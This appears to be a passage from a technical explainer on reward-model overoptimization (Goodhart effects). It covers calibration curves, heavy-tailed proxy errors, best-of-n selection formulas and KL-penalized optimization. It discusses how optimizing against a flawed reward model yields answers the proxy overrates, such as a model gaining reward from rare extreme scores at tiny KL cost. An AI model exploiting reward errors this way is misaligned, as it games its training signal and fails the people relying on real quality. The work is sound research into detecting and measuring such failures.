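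The last row can be dangerous. Suppose every residual at low proxy scores is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. At high scores, 99 percent of residuals are zero, 0.5 percent are +10 and 0.5 percent are −10. The mean is zero and the variance is 1 in both places. The 5 percent line rises from −1 to 0, which looks like an improvement in the proxy, but its worst mistakes are ten times larger. Only a line below the 0.5 percent mark would show this, and 384 labels would contain only about 2 residuals of −10. With so few, reading those answers is more useful than fitting a line to them.

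Once the analyst knows how the spread varies with P, predictions should account for it. Bland and Altman give an example in which two observers measured fetal lung volume from ultrasound scans. Their disagreements grew with lung size, so a single range of expected error would be too wide for small lungs and too narrow for large ones. When errors grow in proportion to the measurement, Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms. This won't work for most reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary, but the analyst can instead model the logarithm of the residual variance as a function of P.

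### Two traps of calibration

A flexible curve makes the mean residual zero on the data used to fit it. With bins, the calibrated residuals average exactly zero in every bin. Landesberg and Narayan note that isotonic regression also preserves the average gold score of the labeled answers. A mean calibrated residual of zero on this data is therefore not evidence that the proxy works, because it would be zero even if the proxy were nearly worthless.

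The analyst can check whether the curve has fitted noise by grading some answers that weren't used in the fit. Their gold scores should be close on average to the predictions in each band, and about 5 percent of them should fall below the 5 percent quantile line. It's best to hold out whole prompts, since a curve may predict well for new answers to old prompts but badly for new prompts. Held-out answers from the same pool have the same calibration curve as the rest, so their residuals will also average close to zero. This check therefore can't show what happens when optimization produces a new kind of answer.

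That takes gold labels for the new or optimized answers themselves. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a curve to one model's ordinary answers and found that the curve overrated a deliberately unhelpful model's answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new model or setup. The margin of error for the overall mean is about 0.28 standard deviations with 50 labels and 0.14 with 200. Errors can still cancel out in that mean, which is zero if the mean residual is +0.1 in nine tenths of the range and −0.9 in the top tenth. They therefore suggest checking each tenth separately when the tails matter.

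Best-of-n doesn't change a prompt's calibration curve. If the responses it selects have a mean residual far from zero, the curve is probably poorly estimated at high proxy scores or mixes different prompts.

Isotonic regression also hides real downturns, because its fitted curve can never fall. Suppose answers with proxy scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have average gold scores of 5, 6, 7, 6 and 5, with equally many answers at each score. Isotonic regression predicts 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The fitted curve levels off, and the fall appears only in the average residuals, which are 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1.

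Positive residuals followed by negative ones may signal a real downturn, but noise produces the same pattern. The method merges groups only when the earlier one has the higher average, so every merged stretch tends to start with positive residuals and end with negative ones. If the downturn is real, the pattern will also appear in held-out answers. A spline fitted to the same data can show the fall directly.

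Isotonic curves also stay flat above the highest proxy score with a gold label. If that score is 9, an optimized answer with a proxy score of 12 gets the same prediction as one with 9. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning when more than 5 percent of new proxy scores are outside the labeled range. In that case, they recommend grading answers in the uncovered part of the range before reporting absolute scores.

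### Patterns that look like Goodhart effects

Gold scales have a maximum, so once most answers earn 10 out of 10, the average gold score can't keep rising with the proxy and the residual slope approaches −1. The flattening begins earlier because the maximum limits how far errors can raise a score but not how far they can lower it. If a grader is equally likely to err by one point in either direction, an answer that deserves 9.5 will get 8.5 or 10, which average 9.25. Similarly, a minimum score raises the average for bad answers.

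To detect ceiling and floor effects in the gold scores, the analyst can count how many answers have the highest or lowest mark at each proxy score. If many do, graders can use a harder rubric or compare the top answers in pairs. The analyst can also use a censored regression, which treats a top mark of 10 as "10 or more". If the noise is constant, a ceiling can stop the average gold score from rising but can't make it fall.

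A coarse rating scale may also bend the curve slightly. Choi and colleagues rounded simulated scores to 5-point and 9-point scales, and the share of curves that bent downward went from about half to between 49 and 68 percent. In their summary data, all 32 combinations of rater and quality measure bent downward, so coarse scales are unlikely to be the main cause.

**Yes-or-no gold scores** have a spread that depends on their average. If a share m of the answers at some proxy score are correct, the variance of the gold score there is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when half are correct, 0.09 when 90 percent are, and about 0.01 when 99 percent are. On hard problems, where accuracy might rise from 5 to 50 percent across the proxy's range, the variance rises about fivefold. A Breusch–Pagan test may then find significant heteroscedasticity, but this adds no information because the variance follows from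 the average. The analyst should fit the mean with a method for yes-or-no data, such as logistic regression, and skip the test for spread.

Several answers per prompt provide more information. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) splits the variance of a yes-or-no score into differences between prompts' success rates and variation within prompts. If the overall success rate is 50 percent, the model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, in which case best-of-n can't help. Or it might solve every problem half the time, which gives best-of-n plenty of room to improve the results.

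Pooling prompts can produce a downturn in gold scores that no single prompt has. For example, factual questions might get proxy scores from 4 to 7 and equal gold scores, while requests for poems get proxy scores from 8 to 10 and gold scores 4 points lower. In the pooled plot, the average gold score would climb to 7 and then drop to 4, which looks like a change of regime even though gold still rises one point for each point of proxy within every prompt.

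Pooling can also make a proxy look better than it is. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

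The analyst can remove these effects by subtracting each prompt's average from both scores and plotting the remaining differences, which are what best-of-n depends on. Margins of error should be computed by resampling whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to have similar errors. If 81 percent of the variance in residuals is between prompts, four answers to one prompt estimate the mean only about as precisely as 1.2 answers to different prompts. The 384 labels in a band should therefore come from as many prompts as possible.

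Ties in the proxy scores cause problems at the top of the proxy's range. The judge in Landesberg's study could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. If 40 percent of answers shared the highest score, we couldn't isolate the top 1 percent. Best-of-4 would pick from that tied group 87 percent of the time, and the choice within it would be random. The gold score would therefore soon level off as n grows, even though the relation between proxy and gold hadn't changed.

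The analyst should report the share of ties, plot one average for each distinct proxy score and calculate best-of-n results with random tie-breaking. A finer-grained proxy is better still. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent of 7,000 pairs, and the judge's choices achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement, up from 21 percent. Some of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the totals, and the gains were less consistent in tests with four answers. The analyst also has to convert pairwise choices into scores, for instance with the Bradley–Terry model, before plotting residuals against them.

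## What each kind of error does to the gap: theory

In the simplest model, the proxy score is the gold score plus an error, P = G + Z, where Z is independent of G and averages zero. The residual G − P is then −Z, so the shape of a residual plot depends on which errors are common among the answers at each proxy score.

### Normal errors

Suppose that G is normal with mean μ and variance σG², and Z is normal with variance σZ². By Bayes' rule, the density of gold score g among answers with proxy score p is proportional to the density of g multiplied by the density of an error of p − g. The logarithm of that product is, up to a constant,

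−(g − μ)²/(2σG²) − (p − g)²/(2σZ²).

This is a downward parabola in g, so the gold scores at any given proxy score are also normally distributed. The peak of the parabola gives the calibration curve:

E[G | P = p] = μ + (p − μ) × σG²/(σG² + σZ²).

Gao and colleagues use this formula for regressional Goodhart and interpret it as dividing the optimization between the gold score and the noise in proportion to their variances. The curve is a straight line, and the width of the parabola gives the variance of the gold scores around it, σG²σZ²/(σG² + σZ²). Since this variance doesn't depend on p, the residuals have the same spread at every proxy score. Gao and colleagues also show that the formula holds approximately for other independent errors if no error can exceed some very small size.

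Gold scores are often not normal, but whatever their distribution, independent normal noise of constant variance can't make the calibration curve fall. Raising the proxy score from p to p + h multiplies the weight of each gold score g by a factor proportional to e^(gh/σZ²). Higher gold scores get a larger factor, so the average gold score rises. *Whether or Where?* shows that the slope of the calibration curve at p is Var(G | P = p)/σZ². The slope of the residual is this minus 1, so it never goes below −1, because a variance is never negative.

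The curve can still bend. If half the answers are correct (G = 1), half are wrong (G = 0), and the noise has a variance of 1, then 50 percent of answers with a proxy score of 0.5 are correct. At a proxy score of 3, 92 percent are correct, and the curve is nearly flat because few wrong answers remain to be filtered out. The variance of the gold scores among answers with the same proxy score falls from 0.25 to 0.07, and the slope falls with it. So if the calibration curve flattens while the gold scores spread out, normal noise of constant size can't explain the flattening.

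### Three kinds of noise with the same correlation

Let G be standard normal, and let the noise Z have variance 1 and follow one of three distributions. Normal noise has a density proportional to e^(−z²/2). Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−√2|z|), which has a sharper peak and a longer tail. Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom, scaled down to variance 1, has a density proportional to 1/(1 + z²)², which falls slowly enough to make the noise heavy-tailed.

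For all three proxies, the correlation with the gold score is 0.71 and the best straight line for predicting gold from proxy has a slope of 0.5. Their calibration curves still differ greatly, as these calculated values show.

| Proxy score | Mean gold: normal | Mean gold: Laplace | Mean gold: Student-t | Variance of gold: normal | Variance of gold: Laplace | Variance of gold: Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
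| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Under normal noise, the expected gold score is p/2 at every proxy score p. Under Laplace noise, it levels off at √2 (about 1.41) as p increases. When p is far above any plausible gold score g, the error p − g is positive, and the weight on g is e^(√2g) times a factor that depends only on p. Multiplying the standard normal density of gold scores by this weight and normalizing gives a normal density with mean √2 and variance 1. Answers with proxy scores of 10 and 100 therefore have practically the same distribution of gold scores.

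Under Student-t noise, the expected gold score peaks at about 1.5 when the proxy score is just above 3, then falls back toward zero, the average of the whole pool. A proxy score of 100 could come from an average answer with an error of 100, or from an answer one point better with an error of 99. The smaller error is only about 4 percent more likely, so the score is almost no evidence that the answer is better than average. With normal noise, the smaller error would be about 10^43 times as likely as the larger one.

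The residual plots differ in the same way. With normal noise, the slope is −0.5 throughout. With Laplace noise, it steepens toward −1, and with Student-t noise, it drops below −1 once the gold score starts to fall. For Laplace and Student-t noise, the variance of the gold scores at a given proxy score also approaches 1, their variance in the whole pool. With Student-t noise, it first rises above 1, because answers with a proxy score of 4 include both very good answers and ordinary ones with huge errors.

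This is not visible in most of the pool. At proxy scores of 1 and 2, the Student-t proxy is the best of the three at picking good answers, and only about 1.5 percent of answers score above its peak.

### How the tail decides the limit

*Whether or Where?* generalizes the comparison to gold scores with a maximum and a minimum. Its theorem depends on how quickly the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors. Call the limiting rate λ. Assuming that an answer is one point better reduces the error needed to explain its proxy score by one point, which multiplies the likelihood of that error by about e^λ. At extreme proxy scores, the expected gold score therefore approaches

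E[G e^(λG)] / E[e^(λG)],

an average over the whole pool that gives each answer a weight of e^(λG).

For normal noise, λ is infinite, so the best answers get all the weight and the expected gold score approaches the maximum. For Laplace noise, λ is finite, and the expected gold score levels off between the pool's average and the maximum. For Student-t noise, λ is zero, so all answers get equal weight and the expected gold score approaches the pool's average.

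With yes-or-no gold scores and Laplace noise, a high proxy score can raise the log-odds that an answer is correct by at most λ. If half of all answers are correct and λ is 1, no more than 73 percent of the answers at any proxy score are correct.

The theorem does not cover a normally distributed gold score, because such a score has no maximum. This is why the expected gold score in the first column of the table rises without limit. For Laplace noise, the weighted average still happens to give the right answer, √2. When gold scores are unbounded, the expected gold score depends on how the tail of their distribution compares with the tail of the error.

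The limit alone doesn't determine whether the calibration curve falls on the way there. Independent noise never makes the curve fall if its density is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Normal, Laplace and logistic noise all satisfy this condition. Conversely, for any smooth noise density that the paper considers and that isn't log-concave, some mixture of two gold scores makes the curve fall somewhere.

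Some violations are too far out in the tail to see. With Student-t noise of variance 1 and 30 degrees of freedom, the log density doesn't start to curve upward until 5.3 points from zero, and only about 3 errors in a million are above +5.3. A histogram of such errors would look normal. The heavy-tailed errors can also be rare. If a grading bug gave one answer in a million a Student-t error and the rest had normal errors, the bug would account for nearly all of the most extreme proxy scores, and the expected gold score would eventually return to the pool's average.

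### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, allow gold scores with no upper limit and study how the average gold score among answers with proxy scores of at least t changes as t rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and gold scores have no maximum, the average grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the gold score's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to that of the whole pool.

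The second result requires the error to be subexponential, which is a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. When two independent subexponential errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The gold score's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor proportional to t.

An earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), gives the intuition. Among normally distributed values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are more than 5 above it. Because each further step is so unlikely, a very high total most likely combines a moderate amount of gold with a moderate amount of error. With heavy tails, one enormous value is more likely than two fairly large ones. If the gold score and the error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, a very high total is equally likely to be nearly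 all gold or nearly all error. If the gold score has the heavier tail, strong selection finds excellent answers. Heavy-tailed error is dangerous only when its tail is heavier than the gold score's.

The word "catastrophic" comes from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses one skill completely while learning another. Selection on the proxy ends up no better than random choice, but the technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), gives a short proof that independent error can never make it worse than random. If the error is fixed at any value x, requiring a proxy score of at least t means requiring a gold score of at least t − x, and discarding the lowest gold scores can't reduce their average. Since this holds for every x, it also holds for the pool as a whole.

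Kwa and colleagues mainly asked whether a KL penalty protects reinforcement learning from errors in the reward. With heavy-tailed errors, it may not. Suppose the rewards have the Student-t noise from the table. A model could give answers with rewards above 1,000 one percent of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.17 nats, which is less than that of best-of-2. If it instead gave answers with rewards above 10,000 a tenth of a percent of the time, the average would again rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a rise is possible with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Almost none of the extra reward reflects better answers. With light-tailed rewards, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward.

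This shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. The authors think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow during training, which might still produce good answers.

They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 answers that the language model Llama 7B-chat wrote from random openings, and the scores looked approximately normal. Its scores on 30,000 random token strings were harder to interpret, but partly consistent with a light tail. A search for strings with extreme scores reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's answers, and Llama would almost never write the highest-scoring string. If G and Z are independent, a heavy upper tail in the error would also appear in the proxy scores, so these results are evidence against such a tail. But a sample of 16,000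 will usually miss anything that happens once in a million answers, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

### Noise that depends on the gold score

A proxy can be right on average at every gold score and still make larger errors on some kinds of answers than on others. Suppose half the answers are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and the proxy's errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Their standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones, perhaps because bad answers are more varied and harder to judge.

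| Proxy score | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.5% |

Above a proxy score of about 2.85, which 5 to 6 percent of the pool reaches, the share of good answers is lower than in the pool as a whole. A developer who keeps the answers with the very highest scores would do much worse than one who chooses at random. Bad answers have a lower average proxy score, but their scores vary so much more that they make up most of the very highest scores. Heavy tails aren't the cause, because every error here is normally distributed.

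*Whether or Where?* proves the general version. Suppose the noise is normal, its standard deviation σ varies smoothly with the gold score g, and gold scores are bounded. If the noise is largest at a single gold score, the expected gold score at extreme proxy scores p approaches that score. This follows from the exponent of the normal density, −(p − g)²/(2σ²). At large p, its main term is −p²/(2σ²), which depends on the gold score only through σ. The next term, pg/σ², depends on g directly but grows only in proportion to p.

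If the noise is largest for the best answers, the same theorem predicts that strong selection will pick them, so uneven noise is not always harmful. When it is harmful, common measures of accuracy may not reveal it. In one of the paper's simulations, a proxy that ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly still led best-of-n to choose worse answers as n grew.

Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which the gold score is standard normal. The noise is normal with variance 4 for answers with gold scores between −1 and 1, and zero for all other answers. Nearly all extreme proxy scores then belong to answers in that middle range. Kwa and colleagues say the expected gold score approaches 0 as the proxy score rises, but it should approach 1. The noise doesn't depend on the gold score within the middle range, so the answers there with gold scores near 1 are the most likely to get very high proxy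 scores. Their main point still holds, because the expected gold score would have risen without limit if the noise had been normal and fully independent of the gold score.

Such dependence is likely in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of people rating AI safety research plans. More complicated plans probably vary more in their effects and are harder to rate, so the size of the error would be related to quality. Other good plans, such as formal proofs, may be easier to check.

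### Is a bend regressional or extremal?

A straight downward slope with an even spread is consistent with regressional Goodhart, but it doesn't rule out the other mechanisms. Gao and colleagues would expect causal Goodhart to look similar in their experiments. For example, if informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then adds words without improving quality. Extremal Goodhart could also begin just beyond the highest proxy score in the pool.

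A bend or a widening spread is harder to interpret, because both can come from a proxy that stops working on unfamiliar answers (extremal Goodhart) or from independent Student-t noise. A line through the Student-t averages at proxy scores of 0 and 2 predicts a gold score of 3.7 at a proxy score of 6, where the true average is 0.77. *Embedded Agency* associates this failure of extrapolation with extremal Goodhart. But here the noise has the same distribution for every answer, so the proxy hasn't changed at high scores. Selecting for high proxy scores favors answers with lucky errors, as in regressional Goodhart.

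Some researchers label this case by its mechanism, and others leave the question open. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* calls it regressional in the title, and its authors wrote in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that they "wanted to study regressional Goodhart". Gao and colleagues couldn't rule out that unusual noise caused the fall in their gold scores, but they expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. When a reader later questioned whether the effects could be separated so neatly, Gao replied that noise meeting the formula's assumptions could be cleanly separated, but conceded that the rest of the boundary was blurry.

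Kwa and colleagues offer another explanation for the same decline. They think the errors depend on the gold score, because the open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, and independent light-tailed errors shouldn't cause a decline. Optimizing for high reward may bring out features that the reward model scores high and the gold model scores low. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

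It seems best to reserve "extremal" for cases where the proxy works differently on unfamiliar answers, because those cases need a different remedy. New training data from the extreme region could stop a reward model from favoring very long answers when they are no longer better, but it couldn't enable the model to predict pure noise. *Embedded Agency*'s advice for regressional Goodhart, "just use Bayes", still works with heavy-tailed noise if the analyst knows the calibration curve. In the Student-t example, that means preferring an answer with a proxy score of 3 to one with a score of 10. An analyst who assumed normal noise would instead estimate a straight line and choose the answer scoring 10.

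### Data that can separate them

If the proxy's error is independent noise, answers above a proxy-score threshold can't have a lower average gold score than the whole pool, however heavy the noise's tail. So if the top 1 percent of answers by proxy score are worse than the pool by more than the margin of error, the analyst can rule out independent noise. The comparison has to be made within prompts, because an offset shared by all answers to a prompt can create the same result. A lower average at the top doesn't prove extremal Goodhart, since uneven noise can also cause it. The test can also miss a decline, because gold scores can drop at the top and still stay above the pool's average. In the invented table of eight answers, gold scores clearly drop at the end, but H, which has the highest proxy score, has a gold score of 5, just above the average of 4.75.

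The errors themselves provide more information. *Whether or Where?* recommends taking only the answers with low gold scores, calculating what share of them exceeds each proxy score, and plotting the negative logarithm of that share. Among answers with the same gold score, the only thing that varies is the error. The plot steepens steadily for normal errors, approaches a straight line for Laplace errors and flattens for heavy-tailed ones. With errors of variance 1, the shares are:

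| Error larger than | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 49 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 570 | 1 in 325 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 1,050 |

The three error distributions are hard to tell apart at 2. They are easy to tell apart at 6 if there are enough labels. Among 10,000 low-gold answers, we'd expect about 1 Laplace error and about 10 Student-t errors larger than 6. Collecting that many labels is realistic when a program checks the answers, but probably not when people do. A few good answers that graders wrongly marked as bad could also make the tail look heavier than it is, so the analyst should read the low-gold answers with the highest proxy scores.

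Making the same plot for answers with higher gold scores tests whether the noise is independent of the gold score. If it is, and both scores are on the same scale, a one-point increase in gold score should move the whole curve one point to the right without changing its shape. In the example with uneven noise, the curve would also be much steeper for good answers than for bad ones.

When gold scores are yes-or-no, an analyst can compare correct and wrong answers directly, without assuming anything about noise. The analyst scales each group's density to a total of 1, then divides the density of correct answers at a given proxy score by the density of wrong ones. If the ratio keeps growing near the top of the proxy's range, higher scores select a growing share of correct answers. If it approaches 1, accuracy is falling back to the pool's average, and if it drops below 1, selection makes accuracy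 worse than that average. A developer can use the ratio to predict the effect of selection, but not to explain it.

Even a complete record of gold and proxy scores may not be enough to identify the cause of the gap. Suppose a reward model gives wildly inaccurate scores to answers in an unusual format, and these answers are as good on average as the rest and vary as much in quality. The errors could look exactly like independent heavy-tailed noise, although the cause is a failure on unfamiliar input. The analyst has to look at the answers themselves to find this cause. For example, if the most overrated answers are all longer than anything in the reward model's training data, extremal Goodhart becomes much more likely. Graders can then compare long and short versions of the same answers to check whether length is responsible.

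Another reward model, trained on different comparisons, can also help. If it gives ordinary scores to the answers that the first model overrated, the errors are probably specific to the first model. If it overrates them too, the two models may share a source of error. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging many independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails, but warned that independence would be very hard to achieve. Averaging makes extreme errors rarer, but the tail stays heavy. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the average of ten independent errors is about 100 times less likely than a single error to exceed a very high threshold, but both probabilities fall at the same slow rate as the threshold rises.

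None of these methods can prove that gold scores will keep rising beyond the pool. *Whether or Where?* shows that for any pool size and any calibration curve, there is another curve that gives nearly the same best-of-n results up to that size and then returns to its own average. If the decline affects only one answer in 100,000, a pool of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of containing an affected answer.

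## From the shape of the gap to the result of optimization: theory

An analyst who has the calibration curve for a pool of answers can work out what best-of-n will deliver without running it. The calculation uses ranks instead of raw proxy scores. Each answer gets a quantile u among the answers to the same prompt, so u = 0.9 means that its proxy score is higher than 90 percent of theirs. Write Q(u) for the average gold score at quantile u. The average gold score of the best-of-n winner is then

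V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The proof takes a few lines. The quantile of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that n independent draws all fall at or below u is uⁿ. The winner is the draw with the highest quantile, so uⁿ is also the chance that the winner falls at or below u, and the density of its quantile is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹. Selection doesn't change the calibration curve, so a winner at quantile u has an expected gold score of Q(u). Averaging Q(u) over the winner's density gives V(n). (This assumes no ties. If there are some, each tied answer gets the average gold score of its group.)

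*Whether or Where?* treats this formula as standard and builds on it. Only the order of the proxy scores matters, so a reward model's arbitrary unit and zero point do not affect the result. The formula also holds for averages over prompts if the analyst ranks answers within each prompt before averaging.

With a pool of K graded answers per prompt, we can estimate the expected gold score of best-of-n selection for every n up to K. If we draw n of the K answers without replacement, the answer ranked j from the bottom by proxy score is the best of the draw with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the sum of the gold scores, each multiplied by its answer's probability. At n = K it uses only one answer per prompt, so the curve is noisiest at its end.

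### When another draw makes things worse

Suppose a developer already has n draws and adds one more. The new draw changes the winner only if it beats the best so far, and the winning quantile then jumps upward. It jumps past a given level u when the first n draws are all below u and the new one is above it, which happens with probability uⁿ(1 − u). Adding up the rises and falls in Q along the way gives

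V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at u. The weights uⁿ(1 − u) are never negative, so if Q never falls, V never falls either. If best-of-n does get worse as n grows, the calibration curve must therefore fall somewhere for at least some prompts. On a residual plot with both scores on one scale, the slope there must be steeper than −1, which independent normal noise of constant size can't produce.

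A fall in Q doesn't always make V fall. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the benefit of a tenth draw depends mostly on Q near u = 0.9, and a dip among the worst answers may leave V rising throughout. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls through the top of the proxy's range, V also has a single peak, because each increase in n shifts weight from the rising part of Q to the falling part. Once an extra draw stops helping, no later one will help, so *Whether or Where?* recommends stopping at the first n where the estimated benefit of another draw is zero or negative.

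This rule can stop too early when the average over prompts has several peaks. This can happen, for example, when Q peaks at a low quantile on easy prompts and at a high quantile on hard ones. In that case, it's better to plot the groups separately.

### A fault in the top tenth

Suppose Q(u) = u up to u = 0.9 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at u = 1. The integral is then V(n) = 9(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(n + 1). The table compares this with a perfect proxy, for which Q(u) = u everywhere, and with a proxy whose gold scores start falling only at u = 0.99.

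| n | Perfect proxy | Fault in the top 10% | Fault in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

When the fault is in the top tenth, best-of-4 gives the highest gold score, and best-of-n is worse than choosing at random for n ≥ 15. Yet this proxy would look good in most evaluations. If every answer's gold score were exactly Q(u), the proxy would rank 90 percent of random pairs correctly, and its quantiles would have a 0.8 correlation with the gold scores. If the proxy score is the quantile itself, the residual is zero for the bottom nine tenths of the pool and then drops with a slope of −10.

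A smaller faulty region requires a larger n to do much damage. The winner comes from the top share δ of answers with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most nδ. A fault there can change V by at most this probability times the range of the gold scores. For the top 1 percent, the probability is 8 percent at n = 8 and 92 percent at n = 256. A test of best-of-8 would therefore reveal very little about such a fault, whose full effect appears only when n is around 1/δ or larger.

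But V can start to fall well before that. With the fault in the top 1 percent, V peaks at n = 14, when the fault has lowered it by only 0.07 points. By then, another draw would raise V by less than 0.005 even with a perfect proxy, so a small loss is enough to cancel the gain. For a fault of this shape, V peaks at about n = √(2/δ).

The simulations in *Whether or Where?* also show how late a decline can appear. With independent Student-t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom, V began to fall before n = 512 at every correlation tested, from 0.5 to 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it should eventually return to the pool's average.

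### Gentle optimization

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty responds to the distances between proxy scores as well as their order. Its ideal solution weights answers by e^(tP), where t is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty. Choi and colleagues studied this reweighting when t is small. If d is the KL divergence from the original pool, the average gold score rises by approximately

A√d + Bd.

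To define A and B, let Z be the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean, and let Ḡ be the gold score minus its mean. Then

A = √2 E[ḠZ], and B = E[ḠZ²] − (2/3) E[ḠZ] E[Z³].

A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the gold scores. Small gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence because a slight reweighting changes the average gold score in proportion to its strength, but increases the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that strength. Doubling a small gain therefore takes about four times as much KL divergence.

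Two proxies with the same correlation have the same A, but B can differ because it depends on how the calibration curve bends. Suppose two proxies have normally distributed scores, the gold score has a standard deviation of 1, and the calibration curve is 0.5Z for the first proxy and 0.5Z − 0.1(Z² − 1) for the second. Both correlations are 0.5, because Z² − 1 is uncorrelated with Z, but B is 0 for the first proxy and −0.2 for the second. The approximation is exact in this example. At d = 0.1 the gains are nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.20. At d = 1 they are 0.71 and 0.51. The second proxy's gain peaks at 0.63 when d is about 3.1, where the first proxy's gain is 1.25.

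For normal proxy scores, B equals 2cσP², where c is the coefficient of P² in the quadratic test for a bend. With other distributions, B can be negative even without a bend. A straight calibration curve that rises b points per standard deviation of the proxy gives B = b E[Z³]/3, which is negative when the proxy scores are skewed left. High scores are then bunched together, and the optimizer has less room to move upward. Choi and colleagues report B = −0.073 for GPT-4o's scores on the coherence of 1,600 summaries. By this formula, skewness alone accounts for −0.040 of that value.

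B also weights the two ends of the proxy's range equally. It falls as much when the lowest-scoring answers are worse than a straight line predicts as when the highest-scoring ones are. A fault confined to the top of the range barely changes B. In the example with a fault in the top tenth, using the quantile as the proxy score gives A = 0.294 and B = −0.081. At d = 0.04, the predicted gain is 0.056 and the true gain is 0.055. At d = 2, the predicted gain is 0.25, but the average gold score falls by 0.07.

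Choi and colleagues therefore limit the approximation to gentle optimization and don't treat a negative B as a forecast of decline. They also give an exact result for stronger optimization. At any t, the gold score gained per extra unit of KL divergence is the slope of the best-fitting line for gold against proxy among the reweighted answers, divided by t. So the gold score keeps rising as long as the two scores are positively correlated among the answers the optimized model would give, and the correlation in the original pool matters only at the start.

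### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which errors in a reward model do the most damage under a KL penalty. They assume that the proxy score is a function of the gold score, P = f(G), and that gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the starting model's answers. They also assume that f preserves this distribution, so it only rearranges the scores. For a penalty of strength λ, the ideal optimized model then has an average gold score of

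∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/λ) du / [λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)].

In this setting, Q(u) is f⁻¹(u), the gold score of an answer with proxy score u. The formula therefore averages the calibration curve, as the best-of-n formula does, but with weights proportional to e^(u/λ). At λ = 0.1, an answer at the top of the proxy's range gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one at the bottom. The KL divergence depends on λ but not on f, so comparing two proxies at the same λ is fair.

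Zhang and colleagues considered proxies that score part of the range correctly and reverse the order of the rest. In the case they call "top c% wrong", the best c percent of answers are in reverse order, so the best answer gets the lowest proxy score in that group. In "worst c% wrong", the worst c percent are reversed. The values below follow from their formula.

| λ | KL divergence | Correct proxy | Top 10% wrong | Top 50% wrong | Worst 50% wrong |
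|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

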